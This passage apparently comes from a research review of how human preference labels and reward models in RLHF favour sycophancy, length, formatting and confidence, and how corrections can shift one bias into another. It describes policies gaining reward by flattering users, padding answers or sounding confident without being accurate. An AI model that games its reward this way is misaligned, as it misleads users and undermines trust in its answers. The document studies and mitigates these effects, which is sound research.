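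Those differences look negligible partly because the two answers got the same verdict in 80% to 87% of pairs, so the choice between them couldn't show a preference either way. The next table leaves out these ties and also covers the opposite fault, strongly challenging a user who is right.

| Dataset | Answer with unwarranted agreement wins, when the other has none | Answer with an unwarranted challenge wins, when the other has none |
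|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

The concern about flattery therefore still applies, but more narrowly. In two of the three datasets, an answer that wrongly agreed had at least a 55% chance of winning, and strong optimisation amplified a 55% preference in the earlier calculations. The third dataset, Community Alignment, showed no preference for such answers.

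The right-hand column supports the more charitable explanation. People in all three datasets disliked unwarranted challenges, and in Chatbot Arena they disliked them far more than they liked unwarranted agreement. If an assistant learned from these choices to challenge users less often, the change would be appropriate in cases where the user was correct.

A reward model may not learn to distinguish agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with any user. Telling whether an answer agrees with the user is easier than telling whether the user is correct, and if most claims in the data are valid, agreement predicts winning well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset can favor agreement because the user is correct and still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward, in which case the sycophancy would come from a model shortcut. They didn't train reward models on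 these labels, so they can't say how often this happens.

The grading is also uncertain. The researchers' method matched human verdicts on unwarranted agreement in about 92% of 299 test cases. But when they regraded the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena answers with two other language models, pairs of graders agreed on this verdict only 71% to 78% of the time, and on which answer was more agreeable only 54% to 61% of the time. The overall gaps were still positive with every grader, at 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. Random grading errors would pull the percentages in the last table towards 50%, so the true preferences may be stronger than the table shows.

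### Judging answers to one's own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest why some datasets might favour agreement more than others. An annotator may choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder, even if she knows the user is wrong, or because she shares the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when the annotator is the user. The researchers therefore conjecture, but did not test, that reward models and policies are more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts than when somebody else does the labelling.

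Whether the gaps in the three datasets bear on the conjecture depends on who wrote the prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF crowdworkers as choosing answers as if they had written the requests, but according to Anthropic's account, they had written them. Chatbot Arena's voters also write their own questions. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues supplied some of the opening prompts, and annotators wrote the others and every later message.

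All three datasets therefore contain many judgments by the person who wrote the prompt. As the conjecture predicts, the gap is smallest in Community Alignment, the only one where other people wrote some of the prompts. But Community Alignment also has different annotators, more conversations about personal matters, and answers that the researchers deliberately varied. Any of these differences could explain the small gap. Translation doesn't explain it, because the gap is only +0.7 among the English-language pairs.

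People also don't necessarily believe the prompts they write. A crowdworker who has to come up with many conversations may invent a user with a false belief, and she gains nothing from having that belief confirmed. Chatbot Arena's voters are more likely to mean what they write, and the tone of their messages predicted their votes. When a claim was valid, the gap was 21.8 points if the user seemed to want confirmation and 13.4 if the user invited criticism. When a claim was invalid and the user invited criticism, the gap was −3.5, so these voters may even have preferred the less agreeable answer. This pattern is consistent with voters wanting the kind of response they ask for, which isn't quite the same as sharing a misconception.

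Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from easy ones, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, to hard ones, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each misconception, five independent crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and an answer that agreed with the user. The researchers had used a reward model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates, so it was unusually persuasive.

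Annotators usually preferred the correction to the false answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Independent labelling therefore doesn't prevent people from choosing a false answer when they can't tell that it is false. The experiment didn't test whether people choose false answers more often when the misconception is their own.

A direct test would ask other people to relabel pairs already labelled by whoever wrote the prompts. Detecting a difference between a 60% and a 55% preference for unwarranted agreement would take about 1,500 informative pairs in each group. Only about 15% of the HH-RLHF pairs were informative in this sense, so researchers would need roughly 10,000 pairs with a claim in them. Some projects already separate prompt writing from labelling. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), more than 13,000 volunteers wrote prompts, wrote replies and ranked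 replies as separate tasks. If the records show who did each task, researchers could compare rankings by a prompt's writer with those by other people.

### Length, formatting and familiar wording

A program can measure some features without asking a language model for its opinion. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each one, and its operators worried that models were gaining votes through long, heavily formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added style to the formula:

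P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two models, and each z measures how much the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text or lists. The weights g account for whatever the style features can explain, so the scores s reflect what remains.

Length had by far the largest weight, at about 0.25 for a difference of one standard deviation. An answer that much longer than its rival would win 56% of the time if the models were otherwise equal, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's rating scale. The weights for lists, headings and bold text were all between 0.02 and 0.03. When the ratings accounted for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B moved up.

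The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer. If a model writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, and this helps the reader, the adjustment takes away credit the model deserves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go along with real quality in ways their data can't separate.

People may also prefer text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) compared pairs of answers in the HelpSteer dataset that annotators had rated equally correct. It measured how typical each answer was by the probability assigned to it by a language model with no preference training. Annotators tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The paper relates this to psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

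A taste for typical text matters because it acts on the same probabilities that the policy starts from. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality of an answer plus α · log π₀(answer), where π₀ is the starting model. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer)^(1 + αβ) · e^(β · quality)

with β standing for optimisation pressure, as before. With α = 0.1 and β = 10, the exponent on π₀ is 2. If the starting model was three times as likely to give one answer as another of equal quality, the trained policy is nine times as likely to. Common phrasings crowd out rare ones, although nobody judged the rare ones to be worse. As with length, the familiar answer may have had merits that a rating for correctness doesn't capture, such as being easier to read.

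### Features that nobody listed in advance

A regression can detect preferences only for the features researchers include in it, so *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) uses an algorithm to find the features. The researchers convert both answers in a comparison into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each difference from a few recurring patterns. A language model describes each pattern in words based on examples, and a regression estimates how each pattern affects an answer's chance of winning.

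Across seven datasets, a small number of these patterns accounted for most of what an opaque reward model could predict. Preferences varied by source: Reddit users favoured jokes and an informal tone, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavoured them. Chatbot Arena voters tended to vote against refusals, often choosing toxic answers instead. A study of only length and sycophancy would have missed this. The method depends on a language model to name each pattern correctly, and the model may name only one quality when a pattern mixes two.

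No method can detect a preference for something that annotators never saw. Zhang and colleagues tested how often the answers people compare leave out certain values. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and asked about 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among answers reflecting different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within each country. But when the researchers drew four answers independently from a single AI model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

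The lack of variety among answers limited what models could learn. The researchers labelled answers to PRISM's prompts with an automated judge that always favoured a chosen value, then trained models on those labels. Models trained on independently drawn answers, even from 21 different AI models, beat the original models by that judge's standard only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

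The same problem affects agreement. Bhattacharjee's main grader found unwarranted agreement in 42% of a large sample of answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, though the other two graders found fewer such answers. The two answers in a pair usually got the same verdict, so the main grader's figure implies that both answers wrongly agreed with the user in roughly a third of these pairs. In those pairs, an annotator who wanted a correction could not choose one, and her label records only which of the two flattering answers she liked better.

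### Shortcuts, merits and companions

Suppose that answers with bulleted lists win 60% of their comparisons with answers that have none. Annotators may like the look of a list and choose it without reading further. Lists may make instructions easier to follow, in which case annotators are right to prefer them. Or the more accurate models may happen to use more lists, and annotators may be choosing accuracy. All three explanations fit the 60% equally well, but adding bullets to an existing answer would have a different effect under each. If annotators like the look of lists, bullets would make any answer more likely to win. If lists make instructions easier to follow, bullets would help a recipe but perhaps not a letter of condolence. If lists only accompany accuracy, bullets would not affect how often an answer wins.

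Adding features to the regression can rule out some explanations. When Li and colleagues left length out of their formula, lists had a weight of 0.11. With length included, the weight fell to 0.03, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers with lists tend to be longer. Length may in turn stand in for something nobody measured, such as the number of useful facts.

Adding features to a regression can also mislead. If the extra words in an answer are what make it more informative, a regression that includes both length and informativeness divides the credit between them, and the split depends on how well each was measured. A program can count words exactly, but a language model's judgment of informativeness is approximate, so the regression will tend to give length some of the credit that belongs to informativeness. Annotators will then look more biased towards length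 than they are.

A reward model trained on such choices may reward lists whatever the annotators' reasons were. Researchers can test this by writing the same answer with and without bullets and comparing the two scores.

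## Controlled tests of reward models

A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature, such as whether the answer uses bullets. If the reward model scores the version with bullets higher, the bullets are probably the reason.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A language model usually writes the two versions, and it rarely changes only what researchers ask it to. A model told to turn prose into a list may also fix the grammar and tidy the wording. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for the list and 0.5 for the tidier wording. The rewritten answer then scores 0.7 higher than the original, but only 0.2 of that comes from the list.

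*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) deals with this using RATE, a procedure that rewrites every answer twice. A language model adds the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare these two versions and leave out the original. Both have the tidier wording, so its effect cancels and the remaining gap is 0.2.

The errors cancel only if both rewrites have the same side effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add jargon for "a technically proficient audience" and to remove it for "a non-expert audience", so the two versions may also require different amounts of background knowledge. For length, they told the model to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is impossible to do literally because extra words either repeat something or add something. Their example of a vague answer is also formatted as a series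 of labelled points, while the specific answer uses ordinary paragraphs, so layout may explain part of the score difference.

### Where people and reward models disagree

The team made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted. Participants from Prolific judged the pairs for the first four features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those questions required knowledge of language research. Four public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, then scored the same answers.

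On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also scored vague answers higher far more often than people chose them. But people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, which scored it higher in 89.5% of pairs.

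People chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, and the reward models scored it higher slightly less often than that. Three language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. In this test, replacing human labels with AI feedback would have increased the reward for flattery.

The 39.4% figure partly reflects disagreement among the people. Three people choosing at random between two answers would score 75% on the paper's measure of agreement, because they would all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The actual scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, although votes for a tie may have lowered them. People tended to prefer shorter answers but hardly agreed on which particular answers were better long. Even a reward model that always scored the shorter version higher would have conflicted with the majority in about a third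 of the length pairs.

The gap between how often people and reward models favoured each feature is a fairer measure, and it averaged 20.5 percentage points. Random votes can't easily explain the gap for length, because the reward models favoured longer answers and people favoured shorter ones.

Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but that comparison ignores the correlations' opposite signs. On average, the models tended to favor features that these people slightly disfavored, so they had not simply exaggerated a shared taste.

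These people hadn't labelled the training data, so the annotators who did may still have contributed to the bias. The training labels favoured both structure and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, structured answers won 65.5% of the comparisons in which only one answer was structured, and answers with jargon won 54.4% of those in which only one answer had jargon.

The rise from 65.5% in the training pairs to 89.5% in the test doesn't prove amplification either. A reward model that had learned a uniform 65.5% preference exactly would give structured answers a 0.64-point lead, so the structured version would score higher in every otherwise identical pair.

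### Who labelled the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues call the winning answers in the training data human-chosen, but people chose few of them. All four reward models learned from the Skywork collection, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled from several public datasets. Its labels came from these sources:

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
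| ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People who scored the answers | 7,221 | 9% |
| People who labelled safety data | 6,709 | 8% |

No one had to compare two answers to label the safety pairs. Liu and colleagues paired a refusal with a compliant answer, then made the refusal the winner if the prompt was harmful and the compliant answer the winner if the prompt was benign. They kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. In the remaining 9% of the collection, the winner depended on people's scores for the answers. The four tested models used a later version of the collection with about 5,000 fewer ArmoRM pairs, which hardly changes the shares.

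The 65.5% figure therefore mainly describes which answers ArmoRM scored higher. ArmoRM may have learned to favor lists from earlier human labels, or it may have used a shortcut that didn't come from annotators. Lists may also have appeared more often in answers that were better for other reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues show that the reward models' preferences differ from those of a group of people, but not how much of the difference came from annotators. Researchers could find out by training a reward model on labels from known annotators, then asking the same annotators to judge the counterfactual pairs.

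### Biases in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four close to the best available and an older one called DeBERTa. They measured length bias on school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more correct. For each problem, they used a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. Padding increased the average length of the correct solutions from 171 words to 477.

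An unbiased reward model would rank a correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct solution was padded. DeBERTa ranked the correct solution higher much more often when it was padded, which is the familiar length bias. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the wrong solution higher when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and appear to have overcorrected.

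A bias toward confident answers persisted in all five models. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher. Hosking's crowdworkers also favored assertive answers, but Fein and colleagues didn't examine the labels used to train these reward models, so we can't conclude that annotators' preferences caused the bias.

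The sycophancy test used only questions whose answers a reward model ranked correctly when the user offered no opinion. It then added a suggestion from the user and measured how often the model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
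| Skywork, based on Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Allen AI, based on Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. DeBERTa's two figures are very similar because it also dropped many right answers when the user suggested them, so its errors may come as much from general instability as from flattery. The Allen AI model more clearly sided with the user. It almost always kept the right answer when the user suggested it and usually dropped it when the user suggested something else.

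Fein and colleagues also report two biases that earlier work on reward models had not identified. First, the models' scores depended on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options, with deviations of 2% to 28%. Second, the scores were related to the styles of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more likely one language model was to write an answer than other models were, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers ranked.

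Annotators are unlikely to have a rule about which language model an answer sounds like. However, this test compared naturally varied answers rather than two versions of the same answer, so a style could earn higher rewards because the models that use it give better answers.

### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) controlled the training data in *From Lists to Emojis*, whereas Bharadwaj's models came with theirs already fixed. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added at most a few hundred pairs in which the two answers were identical except that one had the formatting. The formatted answer was always marked as preferred.

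The test of the resulting reward models compared 200 answers with each kind of formatting to plain versions made by removing that formatting. The table shows how often the formatted version scored higher, with each tie counting as half.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

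Less than 1% of the data was enough to create a strong formatting preference in the reward models, which also changed the policies trained on their rewards. In a model that initially used little formatting, PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly collects new answers increased bold text and lists more than ordinary DPO did.

A few careless annotators might not have the same effect on a normal dataset. In the experiment, no other pair contained a list, so the added pairs were the only evidence about lists, and the list won every one. Suppose a dataset already had 30,000 pairs in which only one answer used a list, and lists won half of them. Adding 500 pairs that all favoured the list would raise its overall win rate to only 50.8%, a reward gap of about 0.03. Small amounts of bias are most dangerous for features that are rare in the data or that almost always appear with some other quality.

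Zhang and colleagues also tested ArmoRM, the source of most Skywork labels. It scored the list version higher in only 50.5% of pairs, but the bold version higher in 98%. If lists alone also had little effect on its scores for the Skywork answers, ArmoRM scored structured answers higher there mainly because of other qualities it rewards. The reward models trained on its labels would then have learned a model shortcut by rewarding the structure itself. The evidence is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues deleted formatting from existing answers, while Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model restructure whole answers.

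### Patterns from the dataset and the base model

A reward model can also learn from how a dataset was put together. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this on human labels from PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different selections of annotators, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and out of it five times. For each pair, they calculated:

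memorisation = average probability given to the recorded winner when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

If the reward model gives the winner of a pair a 90% chance when trained with that pair and 40% when trained without it, the pair's memorisation score is 0.5. The rest of the data would have led the model to predict the wrong winner, so it had to learn that pair individually.

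The researchers then looked for features that predicted these probabilities. In PRISM, where answers came from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written each answer. The reward models did badly on unseen pairs in which an answer from a usually favoured model had lost. In Community Alignment, every answer to a given prompt came from the same language model, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. One of the strongest predictors there was whether the annotator had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education.

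A reward model that recognises an answer's source may rank answers well on a test from the same dataset and badly elsewhere. But the source does carry some useful information, because some language models write better answers than others. Among the 21, those that the reward models scored highest also tended to be people's favourites.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models had to memorise many pairs in which a shorter, simpler answer or a refusal had won. On unseen pairs, the models relied on length and compliance, which the researchers interpret as overgeneralising from simple features.

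The same pattern could appear without any overgeneralisation. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time, for reasons that no model could predict from the text. The best possible reward model would give every longer answer a 60% chance of winning, and would be wrong about every unseen pair in which the shorter answer won. It could get such pairs right only by memorising them. To show overgeneralisation, researchers would need evidence that the model favours longer answers more strongly than annotators do in comparable unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causal estimates.

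Biases may also come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork models that had the same training procedure but different base models. The two larger ones, each with about 8 billion parameters, favoured the user's wrong suggestion 23.7% and 30.8% of the time. Their preference for statements of high or low confidence also correlated to different degrees with whether they had ranked the answer correctly (0.18 for the Qwen model and 0.35 for the Llama model). The labels can't easily explain these differences, though they could still explain the biases the models share.

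A direct test is to remove a feature from the preference data and see whether the bias toward it remains. Zhang and colleagues found that bold text still won 57.5% of the time after they deleted every pair containing it. With 200 test pairs, that is only about two standard errors above 50%. In a later experiment in the same paper, deleting the pairs with bold text or lists reduced bold's win rate to 49%. Together, these results are weak evidence that the bias was inherited from the starting model. That model was also a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already tuned on human preferences, so even an inherited bias could have come from annotators.

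### Training on counterfactual pairs

Attempts to remove a bias can provide evidence about its cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of the new pairs per feature, with some extra examples for structure and jargon.

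Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in how often the model favoured it (percentage points) | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
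| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The slight deterioration for sycophancy and structure could be chance, but the new pairs could plausibly have caused it. In every new pair, the answer with the feature loses, which teaches the reward model to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. People had favoured structured answers about as often as the reward models did, and sycophantic answers slightly more often than the models did, so lowering the scores of both moved the models away from people's choices.

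Training on pairs in which vague answers lose will lower the score for vagueness whether annotators favoured vague answers or the network developed the preference without them. The correction's success is therefore weak evidence about the bias's origin. Together with Zhang's experiment, though, it shows that a few hundred to a thousand well-chosen pairs can move a preference a long way in either direction.

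Pairs that vary one thing at a time would be more informative. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, trained on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. The earlier example, in which the correct answer was always 100 words longer, had neither kind of pair. Kim and colleagues report that training on both kinds reduced length bias and made the policy's answers more concise.

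Researchers could also use pairs with the same content to test the people who labelled the original data. If these annotators choose the padded version, they have a length heuristic. If they choose the concise version or call it a tie while the reward model scores the padded version higher, the model's bias must have another source. The people in Bharadwaj's study mostly chose the shorter version, but they had not labelled the original data.

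### Separate scores for quality and length

Some developers change the reward model instead of its training pairs. An early example, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), proposed sending the features behind length bias to a different part of the network from the other features. ODIN, a later method by Chen and colleagues, gives the reward model two outputs (heads), one for quality and one for length. Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN to formatting.

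During training, the sum of the two heads has to predict the labels:

P(A beats B) = σ([q(A) + f(A)] − [q(B) + f(B)])

Here q is the quality score and f is the score for the unwanted feature. This condition alone wouldn't determine which head learns what, since any division of the total predicts the labels equally well. The method therefore adds a second term to the loss:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) + λ · [ |ρ(q, n)| − ρ(f, n) ]

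In this formula, n measures the feature, such as the number of words or list items, and ρ is its correlation with each head's score across a batch of answers. (Zhang and colleagues calculate the second term separately for the chosen and rejected answers and add the results.) The loss falls as q's correlation with the feature approaches zero and f's becomes more strongly positive. Information about length therefore moves into f. After training, the developers discard f and use q alone as the reward. Zhang and colleagues write that they keep the feature head, but this must be a slip, because by their own definitions that head contains the bias.

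The earlier reward model gave 1.0 for correctness and 0.2 for every extra 100 words. If correct answers aren't longer than wrong ones on average, q can learn the 1.0 for correctness and f the 0.2 for length. The sum of q and f still predicts the annotators' choices, but the policy is rewarded only for q, so padding doesn't raise its reward.

Rare features create a practical difficulty. Fewer than 2% of answers in some datasets contain bold text, so many batches have none and the correlation is unstable or undefined. Zhang and colleagues grouped pairs by whether they contained the formatting and skipped the second term for batches without any. They compared the result with ordinary training and with simply deleting the affected pairs:

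| Method | Bold scores higher | Lists score higher | Chat accuracy | Hard chat accuracy | Safety accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting pairs with bold or lists | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads, with grouped pairs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Both corrections removed nearly all the formatting bias. Deletion also discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate, while the two-headed model did about as well as the uncorrected model or better. A reward model could therefore predict which answers were better on this benchmark without a preference for lists.

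### Why removing length can remove thoroughness

Length is harder to separate from quality than bold text is, because a useful explanation takes up words. Suppose annotators have no length bias and give one point for each useful sentence and nothing for padding. If the number of useful sentences and the amount of padding are unrelated and vary equally, quality and length still have a correlation of 0.71, because useful sentences make an answer longer.

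A correction that requires zero correlation with length can't keep this reward, even though it is exactly right. Removing the part that length predicts gives:

corrected reward = useful − ½ · (useful + padding) = ½ · useful − ½ · padding

The corrected reward adds half a point for each useful sentence instead of one, and subtracts half a point for each sentence of padding, although annotators didn't mind padding. When two answers are equally long, it still favours the one with more useful sentences by the right amount. Balancing the lengths of winning and losing answers, as Singhal and colleagues tried, carries a similar risk of undervaluing useful sentences that make an answer longer.

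*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to fit a curve to the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line. This helps if reward rises quickly with length among short answers and then levels off. But the average reward at each length includes credit for whatever useful content longer answers tend to have, so subtracting the whole curve would still remove that credit.

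*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to training that discourages the reward model from depending on length, and reports better results than those from an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The paper suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with quality. The added term doesn't test this explanation, because it would also weaken a length preference that the reward model had learned from accurate labels.

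Fein and colleagues used a narrower definition of length. They recorded a reward model's internal activations for the padded and unpadded correct solutions and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction p in the space of activations, which they scaled to length one and then removed from each activation h before the model calculated its score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Both solutions in each pair correctly solve the same problem, so p should mostly represent words that add nothing to a complete solution. The correction narrowed the gap between padded and unpadded solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork's Llama model, which had been penalising padding.

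Mathematics is a favourable case because it is easy to tell when a solution is complete. In advice or explanation, readers disagree about which details are padding and which are helpful, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure there. They also found that correcting for confidence can remove useful information. Removing the directions linked to stated confidence raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's larger Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama model, whose preference for confidence had partly reflected which answer was correct.

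### When one bias replaces another

A correction can also pass every test on existing answers and still fail when a policy is trained on the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call one such failure bias substitution. A language model that can no longer gain reward by writing longer answers may instead gain it through confidence, flattery or formatting.

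Training a reward model to remove some biases may strengthen others in its scores. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, whose developers had further trained an existing reward model on pairs designed to remove several biases. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists, which the new pairs didn't address, rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Lamparth and colleagues explain why ordinary tests miss the problem. Many corrections estimate how much the reward depends on length in a fixed set of answers, then subtract that amount. Tests on similar answers then find no dependence on length because the correction has already removed it there. But training moves the policy towards different answers, where length, confidence and quality may be related in other ways. The researchers prove that successful correction, substitution and overcorrection can produce identical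 results on the fixed set, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it.

They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork's Llama reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer (a token is a word or part of one). The penalties shortened the answers, but they also made the policy more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

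Fein and colleagues had found a preference for confident answers in five reward models, including this one, so the policy's answers plausibly became more confident because confidence earned reward. But hedging also takes up words, and a policy under pressure to be brief might drop it for that reason alone. Repeating the experiment with the same penalty and a reward model that has no preference for confidence would help separate the two explanations.

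Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting or overcorrecting it. The same concern applies to a penalty on agreement like the one Shapira and colleagues proposed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies, under best-of-N sampling or further training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

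Fein and colleagues met part of this standard. When they selected the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, their length correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a policy on the corrected rewards.

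## Training experiments with biased rewards

During training, a policy writes answers that nobody has scored before, so a bias that looked minor in tests of the reward model can grow or fade. Singhal and colleagues followed a bias towards length through the whole of RLHF, using reward models and policies based on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-7B. Of their three datasets, only WebGPT contains annotators' judgments, with about 19,600 comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions. The labels in Stack come from visitors' votes on answers at technical question-and-answer sites. RLCD contains no human choices. An automatic procedure asked for a helpful and an unhelpful answer to each prompt, and counted the helpful one as the winner.

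### WebGPT from the labels to the policy

WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons. If they had favoured length equally in every pair, that rate would correspond to a reward gap of 0.23. Singhal and colleagues didn't check which answers were better, so the 55.7% may include many comparisons in which the longer answer was better.

The reward model trained on these labels predicted 61.5% of the choices in held-out pairs. To measure how closely its scores followed length, the researchers had a language model write eight answers to each question and correlated the scores with the answers' lengths. The average correlation was 0.72, so length could account for about half the variation in reward among answers to one question.

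PPO then raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. Answers might have grown even longer without the cutoff, which was 156 tokens during training and 256 in the evaluation. The average reward rose by 0.82 points.

The extra words varied in usefulness. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy added that rolling would be uncomfortable, falling is dangerous, some people choose to stay still, and certain medical conditions cause movement at night. In another example, the starting model wrongly answered that a magnet can separate paper cups from plastic ones. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent most of a long paragraph on the other options.

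### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other improvements by grouping the answers into length bands 20 tokens wide. In each band, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers, and divided the result by the total gain in reward.

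An illustrative case with two bands and 100 answers from each model shows how the method works.

| Length band | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 answers, average reward 0 | 20 answers, average reward 0.1 |
| Long | 20 answers, average reward 1.0 | 80 answers, average reward 1.1 |

The average reward rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Within each band of similar-length answers, it rises by only 0.1, or 14% of the total gain. The other 86% comes from the policy writing long answers more often.

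On WebGPT, only 0.02 points of the 0.82-point gain came from within length bands, a share reported as 2%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

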